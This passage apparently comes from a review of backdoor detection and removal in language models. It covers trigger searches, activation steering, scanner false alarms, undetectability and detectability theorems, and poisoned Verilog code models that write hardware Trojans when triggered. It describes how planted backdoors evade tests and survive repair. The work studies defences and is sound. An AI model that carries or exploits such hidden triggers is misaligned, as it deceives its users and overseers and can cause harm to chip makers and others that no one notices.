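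In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defence is impossible without knowing the attacker's aim, because ordinary models already contain countless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For instance, an instruction to answer in Spanish changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger would. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore produce a great many false alarms.

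In one study, methods that use the model's gradients to build text that brings out the feared behaviour never found the planted trigger. They found generic jailbreaks instead, which made the model misbehave for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler search. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and tried each candidate in about 150 prompts, ranking them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures occurred because the backdoors themselves barely worked.

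This search was easier than a defender's would be, because the trigger was always among the candidates and Hughes and colleagues inserted each candidate at the position where they had trained the trigger to work. A defender could try every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but there would be ten billion two-token sequences and far more of any greater length. Triggers based on a writing style or subject may not appear in a list of such sequences.

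Other candidate tokens were often as effective as the planted trigger. In one backdoored Llama model, half of the other tokens produced harmful compliance on at least 53 per cent of prompts. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. A defender can use the search to find tokens that make a model misbehave, but cannot tell from it whether anybody planted them.

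Hughes and colleagues proposed a second measurement to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let B be a score for how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input x, and let θ be the model's weights. They measured how changes in the input alter the influence of the weights on refusal:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with candidate c) / σ₁(input without it)

Here σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can magnify a small change. A low ρ means the candidate has weakened the link between the input and the weights responsible for refusal. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to bypass these weights, and a jailbreak to lower the refusal score without weakening the link as much. When they kept only candidates with a ρ of 0.80 or less, they eliminated most of the false hits and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. In the post, they report that a search using this measurement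 recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time, while the two gradient methods they tried never recovered it.

That is a real improvement, though the search still missed more than half of the triggers. The threshold is also a problem. Hughes and colleagues set it at 0.70 when describing the method but use 0.80 in the main results, and a defender who did not know the trigger could not tell which was better.

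Signs that a model had been backdoored were easier to find than the trigger itself. Many backdoored models became unusually easy to jailbreak, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to about 10 percentage points. Scores on other general tests barely changed. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could treat these changes as a sign of tampering. But they measured the change in TruthfulQA against a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, which the defender in their setup does not have. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a related ICML abstract, also reports that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

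Repairs also differed between behaviours. Hughes and colleagues removed parts of the backdoored models, hoping that a backdoor would occupy a smaller area than general ability. For backdoors that caused harmful compliance, removing half of the attention heads cut the ASR from about 21 to 10 per cent, and removing half of the MLP layers cut it to 7 per cent. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For backdoors that changed a model's tone, the same treatment reduced the ASR from 46 to about 26 per cent, but general ability fell by a similar amount. Removing 90 per cent of the parts raised the ASR for these backdoors to between 61 and 81 per cent and reduced the models' knowledge to the level of guessing. Neither result is much of a repair, though the judge may have mistaken some damaged writing for a negative tone.

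Qin, Hua and colleagues also let the defender know the behaviour but not the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement about the current year, not arbitrary strings. Their method learns a change to the model's internal activity that produces the unwanted behaviour, then searches for sparse-autoencoder features that resemble this change and might reveal the trigger's meaning. It recovered triggers in models with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

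### Steering with a probe

A defender who cannot find the trigger might still be able to switch off the behaviour. Harabor and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction v to a model's hidden state h while it is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. The direction v comes from the six questions used to build Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes. If v also controlled the misbehaviour, pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction should prevent it.

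Steering along this direction did no better than steering along random ones. The random directions are an essential comparison because strong steering in any direction can disrupt a backdoor by damaging the model. No single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a defence can look harmless on a standard benchmark and still make the model worse to use.

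These results are consistent with Anthropic's, because a probe can detect misbehaviour from a signal that merely accompanies it, and removing that signal may not remove the cause. Anthropic also suggested that the signal might be so clear partly because of how its researchers had inserted the backdoors.

The same doubt applies to many tests of detection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activity, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Researchers usually make their test backdoors this way. A detector may therefore respond to traces of the fine-tuning and miss a backdoor that entered during pretraining, among billions of ordinary documents. Hughes and colleagues also consider their own backdoors unrealistic, because few organisations would deploy such visibly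 altered models. They add that a defence which fails on these simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones.

### When nearly all the alarms are false

Backdoored models are presumably rare, so a scanner of large collections has the same problem as a detector that checks prompts for rare triggers. In an invented example, a model-sharing site scans 10,000 models, of which five have a backdoor. The scanner catches 95 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean ones. The expected numbers are:

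Real alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

False alarms: 9,995 × 0.02 = 199.9

The site gets about 205 alarms, of which about five are real. In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of these that the scanner catches and f its false positive rate, the chance that an alarm is real is:

P(backdoor | alarm) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) = 0.000475 / (0.000475 + 0.01999) ≈ 0.023

Only about one alarm in 43 is real. If half of the 10,000 models had a backdoor, the same scanner would raise 4,750 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 98 per cent would be real. Tests with similar numbers of clean and backdoored models can therefore make a scanner look far more useful than it would be on a public site.

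For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent, or one clean model in 2,100. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports a rate below 1.2 per cent for a method that monitors models in use. That is a good result for a monitor, but a scanner with a rate of 1.2 per cent would wrongly flag about 120 of the 10,000 models. To be 95 per cent confident that a scanner had reached 0.05 per cent, testers would need to scan about 6,300 clean models without a false alarm, whereas BAIT's evaluation used 153 models in total.

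The site could scan the flagged models again with a different method. If the second scanner had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, about 4.5 real alarms and four false ones would remain. But independence is doubtful, because a model with a natural Trojan might set off both scanners. Many of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, whose makers have removed their tendency to refuse requests, might do the same. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models with this word in their names, some with millions of downloads. A scanner that treats easy jailbreaking as a warning sign could flag most of them and would have difficulty picking out any that also had a backdoor.

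A false alarm matters little if the user can download another model, but much more if experts have to examine each flagged model by hand or the site removes honest developers' work. The site might reasonably use the scanner to decide which models to examine first, but not to accuse anyone of planting a backdoor.

The scanner would be more useful for clearing models, as long as the 95 per cent detection rate held. Only about one in 39,000 of the models it passed would have a backdoor, compared with one in 2,000 before the scan. But the detection rate comes from the kinds of backdoor used to test the scanner. If it caught only 10 per cent of an unfamiliar kind, the site would still get about 200 alarms and might notice nothing unusual. More likely than not, none of the alarms would be real, and four or five backdoored models would pass.

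## Is reliable detection possible in principle?

The defences that failed on unfamiliar backdoors may just need more work, or they may face a limit that no amount of work can overcome. Since 2022, theorists have proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect with any feasible amount of computing, under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that others can be detected or removed. All these proofs concern simplified models and particular kinds of attacker, so their relevance depends on how closely these resemble real language models and real attackers.

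### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly plans to sell guaranteed approval to applicants, who would get it by changing a few insignificant digits in their applications. The bank can test the model before using it.

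Their definition compares two training procedures. Honest training produces a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input x and quickly compute a slightly different input x′ that reverses the answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The trigger here is a small change that the key-holder works out separately for each input. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T gives almost the same results on both classifiers:

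|P(T flags h) − P(T flags h̃)| ≤ negl(n)

The number n sets the level of security. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. An efficient test that flagged 95 per cent of these backdoored models would therefore also flag about 95 per cent of clean ones.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two situations. In the first, the bank can only send inputs and read the answers. An attacker can then plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The bank could not find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature.

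If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the theorem covers only two simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, which passes data through a layer of randomly chosen functions and trains a simple classifier on the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting the tampering would require finding a faint hidden direction in noisy data with many dimensions, which cryptographers and statisticians assume no efficient algorithm can do. The guarantee relies on the assumed hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors for random Fourier features and of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) for the single-layer network. An efficient detector for either model would disprove the corresponding assumption.

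This result is much stronger than a successful adaptive attack because a single method defeats every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet.

However, the backdoor may be less useful to the attacker than it sounds. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the version for random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of this backdoor, but a random Fourier features model is far simpler than a language model.

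### How far these theorems extend to language models

The theorem for defenders who have the weights requires a precise description of a clean model. For a layer of random weights, that description is the known distribution from which honest training draws them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no such known distribution. In a model with many layers, signals also pass from one layer to the next, which the single-layer proofs don't have to account for.

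*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to neural networks in general, but only if the supplier obfuscates every model before releasing it. The theorem relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Without the key, nobody can find an input that activates the backdoor, and the obfuscation hides the difference between the code of the clean and backdoored models.

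For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume, but do not construct, a reliable way to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical". This kind of obfuscation remains impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in the theorem must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem does not cover ordinary weights, so a customer could also refuse to accept an obfuscated model.

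Bogdanov and colleagues obtained a result for deep networks without obfuscation. It does not depend on limits to the defender's computing power, because the backdoored and honest models are almost identical statistically. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, no test can do better than guessing by more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that training leaves unchanged.
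- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Language models normally learn their first layer, so they fail the first condition. The attacker's ability also differs from the one in the loan example. For any input, the attacker can find a very different one that produces nearly the same output. This could fool a system that compares images, but it does not make a model write insecure code in response to a trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite a 2026 result on pre-trained image classifiers that relies on the assumption about sparse PCA.

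None of these theorems establishes whether a supplier can hide a backdoor in the ordinary weights of a language model from every efficient test.

### Why poisoned data cannot keep a cryptographic secret

Attackers who only poison data have less control than the attackers in these theorems. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether they could still plant a trigger rule that only they can reproduce. Such a rule would let them keep creating new triggers as defenders blocked the old ones.

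Let V(x) equal 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker trains a model on a set S of m examples in which the labels depend on V. Let B check whether the backdoor activates on an input. The poisoned model then provides a way of computing V:

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the attack succeeded, h_S agrees with V on nearly every input, so the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from m examples. A defender with m examples, each marked as a trigger or not, could run the same procedure and obtain a copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor will not work.

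Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem helps defenders only after they have found triggers, because it assumes they have marked examples to learn from. A company that has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate testing or from investigations after an attack. The theorem also does not show how to detect that a model has a backdoor or how to remove it. It covers dirty-label poisoning, but its conditions do not seem to fit clean-label poisoning, because the triggered inputs in training differ from those the attacker later uses.

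### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask what a detector has to know in advance. They treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses about the N training examples:

Clean: every example comes from the distribution P₀

Backdoored: each example comes from P_b with probability γ, and otherwise from P₀

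The detector receives the trained model and extra clean examples. Its error α is the average of its false positive and false negative rates, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5. Pichler and colleagues call a detector universal if it keeps the error below a fixed limit for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions that differ by a set amount.

They prove that no universal detector can beat guessing if the number of possible examples is infinite. If there are |X| possible examples, the training set has to contain at least roughly this many:

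N ≥ √(β|X| × ln(1/2α))

The constant β limits how similar P₀ and P_b may be. Pichler and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.001. The minimum number of training examples then has only two digits for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. It is about a billion for Adult, a table of census records with fewer than 50,000 rows, and about 10⁹⁴² for MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images.

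The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose that clean examples are spread evenly over all the possibilities, while backdoored ones come from a random thousandth of them, and the detector does not know which thousandth. It cannot tell the two sets apart until an example repeats, which is extremely unlikely with so many possible images. The limit applies even to a detector that sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, so a detector that has only the weights cannot do better.

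The theorem doesn't apply to detectors that rely on certain assumptions about the data or the attacker. For example, a detector given both distributions can use a standard statistical test. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can work in specific situations, but they call the search for a universal one "an exercise in futility". Their definition is very demanding because it lets the backdoored data follow almost any pattern, including patterns that would teach a model nothing useful to an attacker. In a toy example, though, they constructed attacks that evaded a family of detectors and changed a classifier's decisions.

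Ordinary training choices can break a detector's assumptions about clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that flagged every backdoored model in its tests. It also flagged two clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which put their scores 5 and 6 per cent above the threshold. The paper recommends a corrected score, but a company that downloads a model may not know which other training choices would cause the same problem. Not knowing how clean weights are distributed makes it harder both to prove that a backdoor is undetectable and to build a dependable detector.

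### A game that the defender can win

Defenders have better prospects if they only have to judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this task as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defence, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
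3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random for reliable detection to be possible. If attackers could choose it, they could pick two functions equally plausible as the original, and nobody could tell which one they had tampered with.

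The result depends on how rich the class F is, which Christiano and colleagues measure by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is:

max{1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)}

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

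In the winning strategy, the defender runs the suspicious function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs. The chance that this sample includes any altered input is at most one in five. The defender uses the sample to predict what a normal function in the class would output on the suspect input, repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If that differs from the function's actual output, the input is probably a trigger. For example, if the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in ten million, each sample has two million inputs and the defender is guaranteed to win more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

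In a very rich class, this strategy fails because the attacker can change the answer on one input without affecting the others, so the defender learns nothing about the suspect input from normal behaviour elsewhere. The VC dimension of a language model is probably enormous. If it is in the billions, as one might expect from the number of parameters, a backdoor that affects one input in a billion is too common for the guarantee to apply. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because the defender's samples are less likely to include altered inputs.

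Computing power is a further obstacle, because the general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove that it is impossible for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An attacker can obfuscate such a circuit so that the altered answer looks like all the others. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but a trained model could be hard to understand in a less formal sense.

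Christiano and colleagues found a defence that is faster than learning for one simple class of models, decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the input distribution is uniform, a backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs requires a long path through the tree, so the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs unusually many. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, because they examine how the model reached its answer. They would like to see more mechanistic defences, but few examples exist. Detectors that read a language model's internal activity have a similar aim but no comparable proof.

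### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders do not always need to know whether a backdoor exists. They could ignore a suspicious model and train their own, which would avoid any backdoor in it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for ways to remove backdoors without detecting them, using fewer resources than training a new model. They compare this approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

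Their starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose that a program P adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and relies on this identity:

x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

The user asks P to calculate x + u, y − u, and then the sum of the two results, with arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit. P gets each answer wrong 15 per cent of the time, so all three are right at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common final answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker would gain nothing by corrupting the answer to one particular sum, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

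Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct answers follow a known mathematical structure. If the correct answers are close to a linear function, the defender picks random points on a line through the suspect input, queries the model at those points, and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the original input. This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables. They prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

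Their definition of security does not require the defender to recover the true answer. It requires the repaired model g to be essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. In the strongest version:

distance(distribution of g, distribution of trusted models) ≤ negl(s)

Here s is a security parameter, and the defender chooses the distribution of trusted models. An attacker who cannot influence the repaired model cannot keep a backdoor in it. This is compatible with the earlier impossibility theorem, because a repair can make backdoored models and clean models alike without revealing which ones had a backdoor.

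The supplied model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples. The defender also has to know the distribution of inputs and what kind of structure the correct answers have, which is much harder for text or code. The accuracy requirement can also be strict. For linear functions of 1,000 variables, the basic method can guarantee an answer to within δ only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/20,000.

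No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with any other, so cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one.

The proof does not cover rephrasing a language model's prompt several times and comparing the answers, though this might seem equivalent. In the linear case, each query on its own looks like a random input, whereas a rephrased prompt stays close to the original. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that adding small random changes to an input fails when the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood around it. Microsoft found that partial triggers often work, which suggests that rephrasing could fail in the same way.

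### What the theorems mean for real attackers and defenders

The impossibility theorems show that some attack escapes every efficient test, but scanners could still catch many other backdoors. The theorems also describe what happens as the security parameter grows, and do not establish how much computation is needed to examine a particular model with 7 billion parameters. The theorems that favour defenders provide guarantees against any attacker, but these guarantees require structure that nobody has found in language.

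An outsider who plants documents in public training data controls neither the random numbers used in training nor the final weights, so they cannot use the constructions behind the undetectability theorems. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues themselves suspected that poisoning would leave detectable traces. Poisoned backdoors may therefore be hard to find more because of the limits of current tools than because of a cryptographic barrier, although Pichler and colleagues' result still rules out a universal detector.

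A dishonest supplier is closer to the attacker in the theorems and could choose everything about the model. But the supplier only has to get a backdoor past the tests that customers run, not prove that it is undetectable. The measured failures of existing defences are better evidence of whether a supplier can do this than any theorem.

Customers who can only filter prompts and answers face a related limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering harmful content from a language model's inputs and outputs faces major computational barriers. The result concerns harmful content in general and is not specific to backdoors.

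Defenders who control the training are in the best position. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm correctly. This would block their attack on models whose weights the customer can see, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also helps only if the customer already knows which algorithm and data to use, and many customers hire a supplier because they don't know this. Training the finished model a little further takes less work, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

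## What happened when the problem reached hardware code generation?

Chip companies often depend on models that somebody else trained. They may be unwilling to send confidential designs to an online service, and few have enough clean data to train their own model. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) point out in *RTLGuard* that these companies may instead run small models that others have fine-tuned and whose full training history nobody can check. In November 2024, researchers published a backdoor attack on models that write hardware code. Defences for these models came later, and were tested in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

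### From Verilog code to a finished chip

Engineers describe most digital circuits in code, usually at the register transfer level (RTL) and often in Verilog. Registers are small stores that each hold a value, and RTL code specifies how data moves between them and changes on the way at each tick of the chip's clock. Design software converts this code into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout, which a factory reproduces in silicon.

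Before manufacture, engineers check the code with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A testbench can usually try only a small sample of the possible inputs. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion every second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

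Hardware Trojans exploit this gap. Many stay inactive until a rare condition occurs in the circuit, then leak information, produce a wrong result or stop the chip from working. Hardware engineers call this condition a trigger, but the backdoor's trigger is in the prompt and makes the model write a Trojan into the code. The Trojan's trigger may not occur until years later, in a chip that has no connection to the model.

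A software company can send its customers a corrected program, but the logic gates of a finished chip are physical and usually can't be changed. Making a corrected chip often costs millions of dollars, according to *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), and replacing chips already in use may be impossible. Software can sometimes avoid a faulty part of a chip, though, and engineers can reconfigure the logic of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) after manufacture.

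Accidental flaws already get past the usual checks. *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes 98 ways hardware weaknesses could lead to security failures. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of respondents working on custom chips reported success with the first manufactured version, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024, even though verification takes roughly half of project time. Siemens sells verification tools, and companies remake chips for many reasons besides logic errors. The survey also shows that a company can correct a flaw found in early samples by paying for another production run. A flaw that nobody finds until the chips are in use is much more serious.

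### The first attack on hardware code

By 2021, researchers had poisoned models that complete ordinary software code. Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *RTL-Breaker*, describe their work as the first backdoor attack on models that write hardware code. In their threat model, a developer fine-tunes a general language model on Verilog code, some of which comes from public repositories or other outside sources. The attacker can change some of this data, for instance by owning one of the repositories, but cannot control the training process.

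Mankali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data in which 4 to 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Their five case studies used different kinds of trigger and designs such as memory modules, arithmetic circuits and task schedulers. They report that the backdoored model reliably produced malicious code, but give no attack success rate (ASR). Yang, Hu and colleagues later tested this type of attack on three other models. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the ASR was between 82 and 94 per cent on a standard benchmark.

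That benchmark, VerilogEval, has 156 coding tasks with testbenches. The backdoored model's Pass@1 was 0.97 times the clean model's in one case study and 0.95 times in another. If the clean model solved 40 per cent of the tasks, a factor of 0.97 would mean about two fewer correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. A company choosing a model by its VerilogEval score would have had no reason to reject the backdoored one.

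Mankali and colleagues see this as a blind spot in the benchmark. It is also unsurprising, because VerilogEval measures clean performance and its prompts were not written to activate backdoors. Adding triggers to the prompts would not fully solve the problem. In one case study, the malicious code described a slower circuit that still gave correct answers, so a test that checked only outputs could not have found it.

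Mankali and colleagues studied only the model, not the rest of the design process. They did not include designers who actively look for Trojans, and they acknowledge that the usual checks after coding might provide some protection. Their results show that a model can learn to write malicious Verilog, but not how often this code would end up in a chip.

### Why existing defences fit hardware poorly

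Mankali and colleagues argue that existing defences for models that write software do not apply to hardware code, because they rely on the vocabulary of ordinary programs, on rules about their syntax and meaning, and on known software flaws such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it. Verilog describes circuits that operate at the same time, whereas most software is a sequence of instructions. A scanner built to detect typical software mistakes will therefore miss many hardware flaws.

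Simple precautions can also make a model worse at writing code. Mankali and colleagues removed all comments from the training code, since comments can carry part of the poison. The model's Pass@1 fell by a factor of 1.62, which would reduce a score of 40 per cent to about 25. Comments evidently help a model to connect an engineer's request with the code that fulfils it. Good Verilog examples are also much scarcer than good software examples, so developers have less data to spare.

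Many general defences for language models delete or rewrite suspicious words, but a small change to a hardware specification can change the circuit. A specification may also be long and full of technical terms that a filter trained on ordinary prose may flag as unusual. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested ONION, the filter that removes words that seem out of place, set to delete five words from each prompt. It left an average ASR of 60 per cent on VerilogEval, but only 12 per cent on ResBench, a set of 56 hardware tasks with much shorter prompts. It also made the models' code worse on VerilogEval.

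General methods can still help. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali adapted two of them to hardware code, and both reduced a poisoned model's attack success rate from 91 per cent to less than 25 per cent. Adapting them required trusted examples of hardware code, which a defender would have to collect first.

### How long did a defence take?

The earliest defence found in a literature search that specifically targets backdoors in Verilog models is by Yang, Hu and colleagues. They published it in February 2026, about 15 months after RTL-Breaker. In December 2025, the Verilog review by Yang and colleagues still described defence research as lagging behind attacks.

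However, the wait for any defence at all was shorter than 15 months. In June 2025, seven months after RTL-Breaker, *SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested machine unlearning as a way to remove malicious code, leaked designs and memorised test questions from a hardware model. Five of the nine researchers had also worked on RTL-Breaker. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary Verilog examples combined with 835 poisoned designs, then tried to make it forget the poisoned ones.

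Unlearning adjusts the model's weights θ so that it gets worse at the data to forget and stays good at the data to keep:

minimise over θ: L_keep(θ) − λ × L_forget(θ)

L is the model's error on each dataset, and λ sets how strongly training favours forgetting. Wang and colleagues compared six variations on this idea. One of their measures was the share of a poisoned design that the model reproduced in the right order:

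overlap = (length of the longest sequence shared by the design and the model's answer) / (length of the design)

The poisoned model scored 94.3 per cent and a clean model 74.3. The clean model probably scored so high because most of a poisoned design is ordinary Verilog. A good repair should therefore bring the score down to about 74 per cent, and the method that Wang and colleagues preferred reached 72.5. More aggressive methods reduced it to less than 3 per cent, probably because the model could no longer write such circuits. In a related test with memorised benchmark questions, a model repaired with the most aggressive method solved almost no coding tasks.

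Unlike a practical backdoor defence, SALAD requires the defender to already have the malicious examples, which a company that downloads a finished model does not have. Wang and colleagues measured how well the model had forgotten those examples, but did not report an attack success rate for prompts containing the trigger. A model could stop reproducing the poisoned designs and still respond to the trigger in a new task.

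*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) followed in April 2026 with a way to filter training data, and RTLGuard, a method for repairing a finished model, appeared in August. By then, hardware code had more papers that tested defences (four) than well-known attack papers (one), although a few groups had done nearly all the work. One laboratory at the University of Central Florida produced both SafeTune and RTLGuard. In May 2026, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026), a review by three of the researchers behind RTL-Breaker, still offered SALAD as the remedy for malicious backdoors.

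Mankali and colleagues also made some of the defence work easier by releasing their attack framework and data. Wang and colleagues used the malicious designs, and Yang, Hu and colleagues used the attack as one of their tests.

### Comparing the full request with a stripped one

Semantic Consensus Decoding works while the model is writing code, and it starts from a guess about where attackers put triggers. The functional requirements in a specification, such as the number of bits or the way a circuit resets, determine what the circuit must do. Other parts express preferences about style or quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that attackers strongly prefer to hide triggers in these preferences, because changing functional requirements is more likely to make the code fail its testbench. They point out that five existing attacks fit this pattern.

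The defence first uses a separate small model to remove everything except the functional requirements. Two experienced Verilog engineers prepared 100 examples of this, and larger language models used them to produce and check about 9,600 more for training. The small model does not look for triggers, so it needs no information about the attack.

Generating code from the stripped specification alone would be simple, but harmless preferences often contain useful guidance. The code-writing model therefore calculates its scores for the next token twice, once from the full specification and once from the stripped one. The defence measures how far the two sets of scores differ:

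D = √(average over all tokens of (full score − stripped score)²)

It then combines them:

final score = stripped score + w × (full score − stripped score), where w = e^(−βD)

The weight w determines how much influence the removed text keeps. Yang, Hu and colleagues set β to 1.5, so when the two sets of scores hardly differ (D = 0.1), w is about 0.86 and the full specification has nearly its normal effect. When D is 2, w falls to 0.05 and the model relies almost entirely on the stripped version. A trigger that suddenly makes malicious code much more likely should increase D and so weaken its own effect.

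Yang, Hu and colleagues derive a limit from this. Suppose that a trigger raises the score of a malicious token by Δ, and that D is about equal to Δ. The increase that remains after the defence is:

Δ × e^(−βΔ) ≤ 1 / (βe) ≈ 0.25 when β = 1.5

Making the trigger stronger beyond that point does not help the attacker. But the formula assumes that the stripped specification no longer contains the trigger and that D matches the size of the increase. Yang, Hu and colleagues do not prove that either assumption always holds, so the formula does not guarantee protection against every attacker.

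They fine-tuned CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder models with about 7 billion parameters on Verilog data, 5 per cent of it poisoned. They compared their defence with ONION and two ways of rewriting the prompt with GPT-5: paraphrasing it, or translating it into Chinese and back. The table shows the ASR on VerilogEval, averaged over the three models:

| Type of trigger | No defence | ONION, five words removed | Translation and back | Paraphrasing | Semantic Consensus Decoding |
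|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 90.2% | 36.3% | 51.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary sentence | 89.1% | 65.0% | 68.2% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Natural wording, as in RTL-Breaker | 88.2% | 79.5% | 86.1% | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| Average | 89.2% | 60.3% | 68.6% | 23.9% | 2.2% |

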